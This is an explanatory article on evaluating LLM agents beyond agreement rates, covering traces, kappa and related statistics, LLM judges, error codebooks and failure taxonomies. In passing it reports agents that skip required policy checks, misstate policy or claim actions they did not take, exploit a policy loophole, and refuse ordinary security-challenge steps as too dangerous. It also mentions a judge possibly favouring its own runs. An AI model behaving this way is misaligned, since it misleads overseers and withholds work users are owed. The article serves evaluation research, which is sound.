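# Evaluating LLM agents beyond agreement rates: error clusters, counterfactual prompts and human audits

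## Agents, traces, reference labels and agreement rates

Evaluating an AI agent means finding out how well it does its work and how it goes wrong. Businesses and researchers now give language models, the systems behind chatbots, tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software, searching through documents or answering a customer's complaint. To judge whether an agent is good enough to use, they commonly measure its agreement rate, the percentage of its decisions that match decisions someone has marked as right. This rate is easy to compute and compare, but it leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on the same tasks every time from one that fails equally often but at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file.

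### An agent at work

An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, taking actions or making decisions. It usually has tools, which are ordinary software functions such as a database query or a payment command. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop inside a "scaffold", the program that manages the model's calls, tools and context. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says.

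For example, a shop might use an agent to decide refund requests. When a customer writes to ask for her money back, the agent reads the message, calls a tool that fetches the order record, applies the shop's written refund policy, and approves or denies the request.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. If the shop gives its agent the same request ten times, the ten runs may end differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured this inconsistency with a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) involving simulated retail and airline customers. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task on all of eight attempts was only about 25%.

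A trace is the full record of a run: messages, the model's reasoning where it is visible, tool calls, tool results and the final output. Many papers call it a trajectory, a transcript or a log. For the invented refund agent, the trace would contain the customer's message, the order lookup and its result, any visible reasoning about the policy, and the reply.

A trace can reveal failures that the final reply doesn't show. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk that handles refunds. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm that the item is eligible before issuing a refund. But the refund tool pays out even if the agent skips the eligibility check, as a real payment system would. An agent that skips the check and still refunds the correct amount sends the customer the same reply as an agent that followed every step, so only the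 trace distinguishes them. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that traces also reveal failures that have little to do with ability, such as software bugs and refusals.

Reading traces is slow. Annotators for *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a collection of human ratings of automatic criticism, needed about 20 minutes for each customer-service trace. Developers therefore leave much of the reading to a judge, a language model that gives a verdict on an agent's run. Some judges receive the whole trace, and others receive only the request and the final reply.

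### Three comparisons called agreement

Evaluators use the word "agreement" for three different comparisons, and a bare percentage gives no clue to which one they made.

The most familiar comparison sets the agent's decision beside a reference decision. It measures how often the agent decides correctly, provided that the reference is right. Du, Li and Huang (2026) made this comparison in *Reviewing the Reviewer* for a language-model system that rules on sellers' appeals at an online marketplace. A plain language model matched the human experts' decisions in 70.8% of the test cases. A version that also represented the checks behind each decision and retrieved similar past cases matched them in 95.8% of the test cases, and in 96.3% of cases once in use.

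Comparing a judge's verdict with a human's on the same run tests whether the judge can stand in for the human reader. It does not measure the agent's quality, since a judge can accurately recognise the failures of a poor agent. In *Counsel*, judges flagged the steps of a trace that looked mistaken, and annotators then checked each flag. The strongest judge got the location right about 88% of the time and gave sound reasoning about 65% of the time. Annotators rated only what the judges had flagged, so neither figure accounts for errors the judge missed.

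Finally, two people can label the same runs independently. Their agreement shows whether the task and the rules are clear enough for competent reviewers to reach the same verdict. Anthropic's criterion for a good test task is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. Pisupati and colleagues gave 15 traces to all three of their annotators and obtained a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. This statistic, like Cohen's kappa for two raters, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

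A single run of the invented refund agent can raise some of these rates and lower others without any inconsistency. Suppose the agent denies a request when the reference decision is to approve it, so agent and reference disagree. A judge reads the trace and fails the run, as does a human reviewer, so judge and human agree. A second human reviewer finds the policy ambiguous and passes the run, so the two humans disagree.

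### Where reference labels come from

A reference label is the answer, decision or verdict that an evaluator compares others to. Evaluators get these labels in several ways, all of which produce some errors.

For programming and data analysis, the label often comes from running code. DA-Code, a benchmark of data-science tasks, runs the agent's program and compares the resulting tables with stored ones. This comparison is objective, but it can be stricter than the task. Pisupati and colleagues describe an agent that computed the right prices but failed because it rounded them to two decimals, while the stored table kept every decimal place. The instructions had not mentioned rounding.

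For agents that change records, an evaluator can inspect the final state of the database. In τ-bench, an agent passes if the records match a goal state that annotators prepared and it has told the customer what was required, whatever course the conversation took. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent might issue a return without getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. The weakness is worse when the agent should refuse a request, since the correct final state is then no change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket, where an agent that does nothing passes. According to the paper, such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones.

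A database label can also cause a good run to be graded as a failure. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, derives the goal state from an annotated solution, which *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) calls only "one valid way" to meet the request. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result.

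Experts decide cases that no program can settle. At the marketplace that Du and colleagues studied, a second reviewer re-examines each appeal that a first reviewer rejects, and the second decision serves as the reference. Second reviewers often overturn the first decision after additional checks, such as validating an invoice or consulting a supplier database. The first reviewer may have reasoned well from less evidence. The second reviewer may not have checked everything either, so the reliability of an expert label is limited by the evidence the expert examined.

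When a case has several labels, evaluators can use the majority label. This corrects individual mistakes but not errors that all the labelers share. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three language models each sorted 150 failed runs into seven kinds of failure, and at least two models agreed on 88% of the runs. But automatic rules had put 45 of the runs into two kinds that none of the models ever chose. Those two kinds depend on technical flags that the researchers had removed from the records before the models labeled them.

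According to Dubois and colleagues, the right source of reference labels depends on the question. A direct measurement or one careful reader is enough for an objective question, but a subjective one needs several raters because they will often disagree. One reader could therefore check whether the invented refund agent opened the order record, but it would take several to judge whether the agent explained a denial considerately.

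### Sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals

When a judge errs, it either fails a good run or passes a bad one, and an agreement rate adds the two together. Judge sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts. Judge specificity is the share of failed runs that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write them as conditional probabilities:

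- sensitivity: q₁ = Pr(judge accepts | the run is successful)
- specificity: q₀ = Pr(judge rejects | the run has failed)

In their framework, the human label determines which runs are successful, and they assume that people agree or have already resolved any disagreements. A mistake in the human labels therefore distorts both figures.

*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of question answering rather than of agents, gives a small set of counts on which to try the definitions. Two people who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled 60 answers. They agreed on 52, and adjudication settled the other eight. Against these final labels the judge's verdicts fell as follows:

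| | Final human label: correct | Final human label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 16 | 0 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 34 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 50 of the 60 answers (83%). The judge rejected all 34 wrong answers, a specificity of 100%, but accepted only 16 of the 26 right ones, a sensitivity of 62%. The ten right answers it rejected differed from the expected answer only in wording, in the name used or in the unit.

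Either figure can look excellent while the judge is useless. Mohammadi started from runs that were correct by construction and planted a single fault in copies of them, which gave 100 clean and 300 faulty runs. One judge, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, rejected 99% of the faulty runs. It also rejected every clean one, so its specificity was almost perfect and its sensitivity zero. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, did far better when told to check each step: it rejected 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones. Shown only the request and the reply, the same model rejected 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. On the faults that left the reply unchanged, it rejected the faulty runs exactly as often as the clean runs from which they came. (Mohammadi counts a fault as the positive case, so in his paper the words sensitivity and specificity trade places.)

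These shares come from samples, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different shares. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the sampling. Small samples give wide intervals. If we treat the 60 answers above as a simple random sample, Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a sensitivity between 43% and 78% and a specificity of at least 90%.

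Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the true error rate is zero. Qwen2.5 14B, checking each step, wrongly rejected none of 100 clean runs, but the interval for that error rate still reaches 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that in a service where 5% of runs are faulty, every rejection would be correct at the observed rates, but only 55% would be if the false rejection rate were 3.6%. The interval accounts only for random sampling variation, so even a narrow one is falsely reassuring if the reference labels are wrong or the sample comes from the wrong population of runs.

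### Three methods and the order of work

The first way to learn more than an agreement rate shows is to group failed runs by kind, either by hand under written definitions or automatically by similarity, to see where errors concentrate. To find out what causes the errors, an evaluator can write counterfactual prompts, which are copies of an input with one factor changed, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, the shop could resubmit a refund request with an angry tone instead of a polite one, keeping the facts of the order the same. A human audit here means a planned review in which people check a sample of runs under written rules to find out whether the labels can be trusted.

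Dubois and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, recommend reading traces before building a judge. An evaluator first states the purpose of the analysis, gathers the traces in a database, reads some of them, and narrows the question to signals that a judge could detect. The evaluator then builds the judge, validates it against human labels and uses its results. They illustrate the value of early reading with agents that had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges. The team looked at low-scoring traces and found runs in which the agent had declined key steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals phrased differently, so the team wrote a judge with four defined categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and compared its verdicts with a researcher's labels.

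For the invented refund agent, the shop would start by collecting complete traces and reading both approvals and denials. It would then define error categories, count the errors in each, and choose a suspected cause to test with counterfactual prompts. People would audit a sample that includes runs the judge accepted, because reviewing only rejections cannot reveal failures the judge missed. The shop can use the audit's labels to correct the success rate calculated from the judge's verdicts. In practice, the steps don't always run in order. A reader who finds a badly worded task or a wrong reference label has to fix it and run that part again, and the shop has to repeat the validation if it changes the judge model.

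## What a single agreement rate conceals

Suppose the shop tests its invented refund agent on 1,000 requests and already knows the correct decision for each. The reference decision is to approve 900 of them and deny 100. The agent's decisions fall as follows:

| | Agent approves | Agent denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: approve | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Reference: deny | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

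The agent and the reference agree on 880 approvals and 40 denials out of 1,000 requests, so the agreement rate is 92%. The agent approves 98% of the valid requests, but also 60 of the 100 it should deny. A program that approved everything would agree with the reference 90% of the time. The agent agrees on only 20 more requests than that program would, because it correctly denies 40 invalid requests but wrongly denies 20 valid ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each mistake costs the shop, and the agreement rate weights both mistakes equally.

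### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is defined as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce.

To find pₑ for the refund agent, imagine that it approves the same share of requests as before, 94%, but picks them without reading them. The reference approves 90%. The calculation then runs:

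- both approve: 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846
- both deny: 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006
- chance agreement: pₑ = 0.846 + 0.006 = 0.852
- kappa: κ = (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.068 / 0.148 = 0.46

The agent's agreement rate is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For the program that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so its kappa is zero.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed both the agreement rate and kappa for 21 judges. One of their tests was MT-Bench, in which a judge reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.511, although it matched the human label in 84.9% of cases. For all 21 judges, the agreement rate was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, a gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

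Chance explains only part of the gap between the agreement rate of 0.849 and the kappa of 0.511. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third because there are three possible labels. With that baseline, an agreement rate of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement rate excludes every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If it does, a kappa of 0.511 with the same baseline means that judge and human agreed on only about 67% of all comparisons. An evaluator comparing kappa with an agreement rate should first check that both cover the same cases.

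### Which way the errors go

Kappa, like the agreement rate, combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers in one number. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tested agents on long data-analysis sessions and had a judge compare each answer with a stored one. Three people reviewed 450 answers between them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.86. Of the 31 disagreements, 22 were wrong answers that the judge had accepted and 9 were right answers that it had rejected.

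Part of that imbalance comes from the sample. Xu and colleagues chose it so that the judge had accepted about half of the answers, while the five agents' average scores on the whole benchmark ranged from 32% to 48%. That choice doesn't affect the rate at which reviewers overturned each kind of verdict. They overturned about 10% of the acceptances (22 of 229) and 4% of the rejections (9 of 221), so an acceptance from this judge deserves less trust than a rejection. Only one person reviewed each answer, so some of the 31 disagreements may be the reviewer's mistake. The counts also pool all five agents, but a judge can err more often on one agent than on another, which matters when its verdicts are used to compare agents.

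The direction of error matters most when someone acts on individual verdicts. In an average score, wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections partly cancel out. But if the shop used a judge to decide which of the refund agent's runs a person should review, a wrongful rejection would only waste a few minutes of the reviewer's time, while a wrongful acceptance would let a bad refund through without review.

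Checking that a judge agrees with itself doesn't rule out bias, because it can be biased in the same way every time. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same MT-Bench comparisons with Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, it gave almost identical verdicts (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect). But when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict in 19% of cases.

### Where the errors fall

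Two judges with the same agreement rate may need different fixes, depending on whether their errors are scattered or concentrated. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search to write references for 931 scientific papers in BibTeX, a format that stores a publication's details in separate fields. Simple matching rules settled most fields. A judge sorted the remaining values into three groups: partly correct, taken from a different paper, and invented. A human then independently labelled 521 of these values and agreed with the judge on 80.4%.

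Two fields, the entry type and the DOI, accounted for 66 of the 102 disagreements. The entry type records, for example, whether a paper appeared in a journal or at a conference. The judge marked every mismatch in this field as an invention, while the human counted related types as partly correct, so they agreed on only 2 of 39 cases. The DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication. When a model gave the DOI of a paper's preprint, the judge treated it as belonging to a different paper, while the human recognised an earlier version of the same work. Without these two fields, agreement rises to 91.1%. The judge and the human were applying different rules, so a clearer instruction might remove most of the disagreement. Scattered misreadings could have produced the same agreement rate, but fixing them would have required a better judge.

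A high overall agreement rate can also hide lower agreement on one criterion. In *ATOD*, Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built synthetic conversations in which an assistant handles several requests at once, and used a judge to assess them. One author reviewed 2,880 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94.0%. On whether an unprompted suggestion had actually helped the user, agreement was 81.6%. This criterion supplied only 190 of the decisions, so even if agreement on it had been 50%, which is chance level for two equally common labels, the overall rate would still have been about 92%. Zhang and colleagues advise caution with their score for such suggestions and don't base their main ranking of systems on it.

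Averages can mislead in the same way when an evaluator compares agents. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash filled in 88.9% of fields correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in 80.4%. The split by type of paper is more useful:

| Share of fields correct | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Much-cited papers, 2010–2022 | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Little-cited papers, 2015–2025 | 86.8% | 77.8% |
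| Papers from 2025–2026 | 83.4% | 54.7% |

Choosing Gemini would greatly help someone who cites new work, but not someone who cites only classic papers. The gap between judges also depends on the type of case. On MT-Bench, the open model Llama 3.3 70B matched 84.1% of human labels and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9%. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on questions with objectively right answers, Norman and colleagues found that Llama scored 66.4% and Gemini 96.4%. Validating a judge on one kind of case is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

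The unit counted can affect the rate as much as the type of case does. Across all three models, 83.6% of the BibTeX fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the entries had every field correct. Similarly, an agent can get most steps right and still produce few sound runs.

### Right outcomes, wrong procedure

An agreement rate can also be high because the reference covers only the outcome, as it mostly does in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on its tasks and had a judge read each full trace. The judge checked whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Cao and colleagues then recalculated the success rates, counting only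 runs that passed all six checks:

| | Retail: success | Retail: success, all checks passed | Airline: success | Airline: success, all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 ranks above Kimi-K2-Thinking on success alone but below it when violations are also considered.

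Cao and colleagues call these runs "corrupt successes", which is a harsh term for some of them. Among Kimi-K2-Thinking's airline violations, 48% were incorrect statements about the policy, and 30% were actions that broke it. The recalculated rate counts a misdescribed rule the same as a forbidden refund. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by severity.

Their evidence that the violations are real is fairly good. They read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. In one kind of false alarm, the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. But they read only flagged runs, so the number of missed violations is unknown. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents. If it was lenient towards its own runs, the violations it missed would be in runs that nobody read, so another judge needs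 to confirm its lead on these checks.

The table for the invented refund agent has the same gap. An approval counts among the 880 correct ones even if the agent never opened the order record.

### The limits of kappa

Agreement and kappa can both change with how common each label is, even when the rater's skill stays the same. Suppose the invented refund agent keeps its error rates, but only 10 of the 1,000 requests now deserve a denial. It wrongly denies 22 of the 990 valid requests and wrongly approves 6 of the 10 invalid ones. Agreement rises to 97.2%, while kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.21.

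Real audits show the same effect. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judge and human labels and found 96.8% agreement on paper titles, with a kappa of 0.54. On page numbers, agreement was lower (81.5%) but kappa was higher (0.67). The title figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.93, so nearly all the titles must have received the same label. With so little variation, five disagreements among 157 titles were enough to reduce kappa to 0.54.

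When every human label is the same, kappa is zero however good the judge is. RewardBench, another set of tests for judges, pairs a better answer with a worse one. Its standard software always puts the better answer first, so the human label is always "first". A judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time agrees with the humans 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%. Norman and colleagues avoided the problem by randomising the order, and the judges' kappas then ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

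Subtracting kappa from the agreement rate also doesn't give the part due to luck. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and report it in percentage points, but the two figures are on different scales. The agreement rate is a share of cases, while kappa is a share of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. When both figures cover the same cases, the difference equals pₑ(1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ), so it grows with the number of errors as well as with chance agreement. For the refund agent the difference is 0.46, but this doesn't mean that 46% of the decisions were lucky.

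The size of the gap depends partly on the judge, although Norman and colleagues conclude that it depends on the benchmark instead. In their own results on RewardBench, where every judge was scored against the same labels, the gap was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21 points for Qwen 3 8B, mostly because Qwen made more errors.

### Two alternatives

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1, a coefficient that stays stable when one label is very common. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on some difficult cases, so two raters who give nearly every case the same label don't automatically get a high chance agreement. With two labels, chance agreement is pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of cases given one of the labels, averaged over the two raters.

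For the refund agent, π for approvals is (0.90 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.92. Chance agreement is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) = 0.91. In the version with only ten invalid requests, AC1 is 0.97, while kappa was 0.21. But the program that approves everything also gets an AC1 of 0.89 on the original 1,000 requests. AC1 is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent or a judge can detect rare failures, though it can be useful for checking whether two human reviewers apply a rule consistently when failures are rare.

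Often the more practical question is whether a judge can replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people and the judge label the same sample of cases. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, case by case, whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining people, counting a tie for both. The evaluator then tests statistically whether the judge does at least as well as the person, after allowing the judge a margin because it costs less. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The evaluator repeats the comparison for each person, and the judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

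This test usefully compares the judge with what people actually achieve, since a perfect score is unrealistic on a task where experts disagree. But because the standard is human performance, the test is easy to pass when the human labels are poor. The margin also creates a problem when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 runs failed and three expert reviewers label every run correctly. A judge that accepts everything ties with each reviewer on 90 runs and loses on 10. It is 10 points behind, well inside the margin of 20, and 100 runs are enough for it to pass the basic form of the test, even though it has caught none of the failures.

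### The full table

At a minimum, an evaluator should look at the full table of agreements and errors, with a separate table for each type of case. The shop would need a version of the table at the start of this section for each kind of refund request, and a similar table comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts. The shop should also calculate the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. An evaluator needs all of these figures to choose what to investigate, whether or not it publishes them.

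Splitting the table leaves fewer cases in each part. The invented agent wrongly approved 60 of 100 invalid requests, an error rate with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69% by Wilson's formula. If the invalid requests fell evenly into five types, each type would contain only 20. Twelve errors in 20 would give an interval of 39% to 78%, too wide to distinguish a serious weakness from a moderate one. Another 1,000 requests chosen at random would add only about 100 invalid ones, so the shop would do better to look for invalid requests deliberately. It would then have to exclude the extra cases from the overall agreement rate or weight them to match their real frequency.

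## Reading traces and sorting errors by hand

The invented refund agent approved 60 requests it should have denied, but the table of its decisions doesn't show why. The agent may have misread the policy, skipped the order lookup or accepted a false claim from the customer, and each needs a different fix. To tell these faults apart, someone has to read the traces, write down what went wrong in each, and group the notes into categories. Social scientists call this open coding, because the categories come from the material rather than an existing list.

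### Drawing runs and taking notes

In the shop's test, 80 decisions differed from the reference and 920 matched it. The shop could read the traces of all 80 mismatches and of 80 randomly chosen matches. It needs the matches for comparison, since an error that is common in the mismatches may be just as common in the matches.

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. For *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with 7,936 runs of programming agents and discarded 825 because of misconfigured test environments or damaged task files. An evaluator should set such runs aside and report how many there were. But filtering can also remove real failures. The team also discarded 1,425 runs that had timed out. Agents caught in loops often time out, so loops are probably rarer in the team's data than in practice.

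The reader writes a free-form note on every run before looking at any list of error types, because a list draws attention to the errors on it. A useful note records the step, the action and the evidence. For the invented refund agent, "approved at step 6, although the order record shows delivery 47 days ago and the policy allows 30" is more useful later than "policy error".

### From notes to a codebook

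Next, the team merges notes that describe the same kind of error. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) merge two labels if they refer to the same mechanism. They split a label when similar-looking failures differ in their cause, in the signs that reveal them or in their remedy, and they keep a category only if it helps with diagnosis or repair. For example, a single "tool failure" category would combine calls that failed because the agent invented a wrong argument with calls that failed because the outside service was down. A developer has to fix the agent in the first case, but changing the agent's reasoning won't help in the second.

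The team then writes a codebook, which gives each category a definition, a rule for when to apply it, and a borderline example. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that mostly solve maths and science problems, lists 17 error labels with definitions and the evidence each requires. The label for repetitive cycles applies when an agent repeats much the same reasoning, query or action without new evidence or progress. The annotator must compare at least two cycles, and a justified retry doesn't count. To record a reasoning error, the annotator must point to the mistaken step, since a wrong final answer is not enough.

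Part of a codebook for the invented refund agent might look like this:

| Category | Definition | Apply it when | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record not read | The agent decides without seeing the order record | The trace contains no successful lookup before the decision | The lookup fails twice and the agent trusts the customer's account: apply, and note the tool fault |
| Policy misapplied | The agent has the right facts but reaches a decision that the policy forbids | The reader can quote both the rule and the fact that conflict with the decision | The policy says "about 30 days" and the agent accepts day 32: do not apply, and report the vague wording |
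| Claim accepted without proof | The agent treats a customer's statement as fact although the policy requires evidence | The trace shows the claim and no evidence for it | The customer sends a blurred photo: apply only if the policy requires a legible one |

The codebook also needs an entry for wrong reference labels, because these may explain some of the 80 mismatches. It needs an "other" entry too. If "other" keeps growing, the codebook is missing a category.

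### Labelling independently

Two people now label the same runs without seeing each other's labels. They should expect poor agreement at first. Li, Bahsoon and Chen got a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot, mostly because borderline cases were ambiguous and annotators read the narrower categories differently. They then rewrote the codebook and its boundary rules. Later, a second annotator who could not see the earlier labels classified 150 failures that developers had reported on GitHub. The new failure-type labels agreed with the original ones at a kappa of 0.65.

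Whenever the team adds, splits or renames a category, it has to recheck the runs it has already labelled. It should measure agreement again on new runs, because both labellers know the expected answers for the old ones after discussing them. Once agreement is acceptable, one person can label each remaining run, and a second person can relabel a random sample as a check.

Raw agreement is especially misleading for error labels because most labels don't apply to most runs, which makes chance agreement high. In *AlphaDiana*, two people went through 42 runs, decided whether each of 17 labels applied, and agreed on 86.8% of these decisions. If each person had applied a label in 15% of the decisions, chance agreement would be 74.5% and kappa would be 0.48. The same caution applies to the language model that labelled the rest of the runs, which agreed with the two people 88.0% of the time on average.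 A separate kappa for each category would show which errors people can recognise consistently.

### Which error to count

A run can contain several errors, so the team has to decide what to count. Suppose the invented refund agent misreads the delivery date at step 2 and corrects itself at step 3. At step 4 it overlooks the words "final sale" in the order record, and at step 6 it issues a refund that the policy forbids.

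If the unit is the whole run, the annotator assigns every category that applies, here one for the date and one for the overlooked words. This works best for measuring how common each error is. Zhou and colleagues use this method, counting each label at most once per run and including errors the agent recovered from.

Another option is to record only the first error. This requires the least judgement about causes, but here the annotator would record the misread date, which did no harm. The decisive error is the one that led to the failure, in this case the oversight at step 4. It is the most useful to a developer and the hardest to establish, because the annotator has to judge what would have happened without it and can't prove that judgement right by reading the trace alone.

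### Tracing a failure backwards

Li, Yao and colleagues devised a procedure for finding the decisive error in a failed programming run:

1. Start from the output of the failed test and find the step that produced the error.
2. Ask which earlier decision led to that step.
3. Repeat the question until the preceding steps contain no error, or until the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.

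Annotators marked the earliest decision in this chain as the responsible step and assigned it one of six error types, such as an edit in the wrong place, an incorrect hypothesis or a misread test result. They had the reference solution and could enter the agent's software environment to check doubtful cases. Each annotator handled all the runs of a given task, which made it easier to recognise the same mistake in different agents.

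Some cases needed extra rules. If a step is only partly right, the annotator counts it as incorrect and notes the doubt. A software installation that fails because of a network fault counts as an error only if the agent could have avoided the problem. When several stages of a run contain responsible steps, the annotator attributes the failure to the earliest stage. A team that adopts the first and last rules will therefore trace more failures to early steps.

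Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs and agreed on the responsible step with a kappa of 0.73. That is good for such a difficult judgement, but the annotators were the paper's authors, and people who had not helped to write the rules might agree less. Ordinary kappa also treats choosing neighbouring steps as the same level of disagreement as choosing steps at opposite ends of the run.

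### How well language models find the responsible step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models on this search. The model is given a failed run in which several agents worked together, and it must name the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark as containing 184 annotations from 127 systems.

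Li, Yao and colleagues ran a related test on single programming agents. Models had to find every step that annotators had marked as contributing to the failure. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged steps that the annotators had also marked) and recall (the share of marked steps that the model flagged). Given the raw logs, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 16% and 19%.

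With the CodeTracer software, the same models scored between 46% and 48%. The software converts the log into a tree that separates steps that only inspect files from steps that change something, and adds a short summary of each. The model uses the tree to choose which steps to read in full. Most of the improvement came from the tree, which suggests that the models had trouble finding the relevant steps in a long log as well as judging individual steps. They still did worse on hard tasks (about 39% to 40%) than on easy ones (51% to 53%).

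Even with the software, only 45% of the steps GPT-5 flagged were ones the annotators had marked (precision), and it found only 51% of the steps they had marked (recall). All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. At this level of accuracy, a person can use a model's flags to decide where to start reading, but not as labels.

### Building and checking a taxonomy

One of the best-known taxonomies (organised sets of error categories) for agents is MAST, from the paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It describes 14 ways groups of agents fail, including faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents and weak verification of results. According to Pitre and colleagues, it covers more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks, and people rather than a model wrote most of it.

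Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also sorted errors by hand in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, which covers three tools that repair reported software faults. Two doctoral students first read 50 traces from one of the tools, proposed categories independently and merged them into nine. Four annotators then labelled 150 failed cases from all three tools, with two people on each case. Pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.72 to 0.77 for both the kind of failure and the decisive step. The second stage took about 620 person-hours, or roughly four per case.

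Pitre and colleagues used language models for most of the reading and sorting. They studied debates, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A model summarised each of 3,211 failed debates and proposed error tags. Software and a second model helped to group the tags, and the researchers removed redundant labels.

To test the taxonomy, three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong before seeing its labels. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's specific labels and 98.1% fitted one of its six broad categories. This tests coverage better than asking people to choose from a finished list, because the taxonomy could not have suggested the errors to the annotators. However, the researchers matched the descriptions to the labels themselves and may have been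 generous.

The annotators then labelled the same debates using the taxonomy. Their broad categories overlapped by 0.82 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two people share divided by the number that at least one of them used. This index doesn't correct for chance. Two of the six broad categories apply to 95% and 83% of the failed debates, so annotators who chose only those two every time would overlap perfectly without reading the debates.

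Neither study can rule out rare errors that were absent from its sample. Liu and colleagues needed no new categories for their 150 cases and took this as a sign that the taxonomy was complete for their sample. Pitre and colleagues measured how many categories appear in samples of different sizes. Random samples of 50 failed debates contained all six broad categories but only 81% of the 26 most specific labels. Samples of 200 contained 92%, and samples of 500 contained 95%. One label, for misreading the output of a tool, applied to only 14 of the 3,211 debates, so a random sample of 150 would miss it about half the time. A small sample is therefore enough to find the main kinds of failure, but an evaluator who worries about a rare and serious error has to search for it deliberately.

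### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

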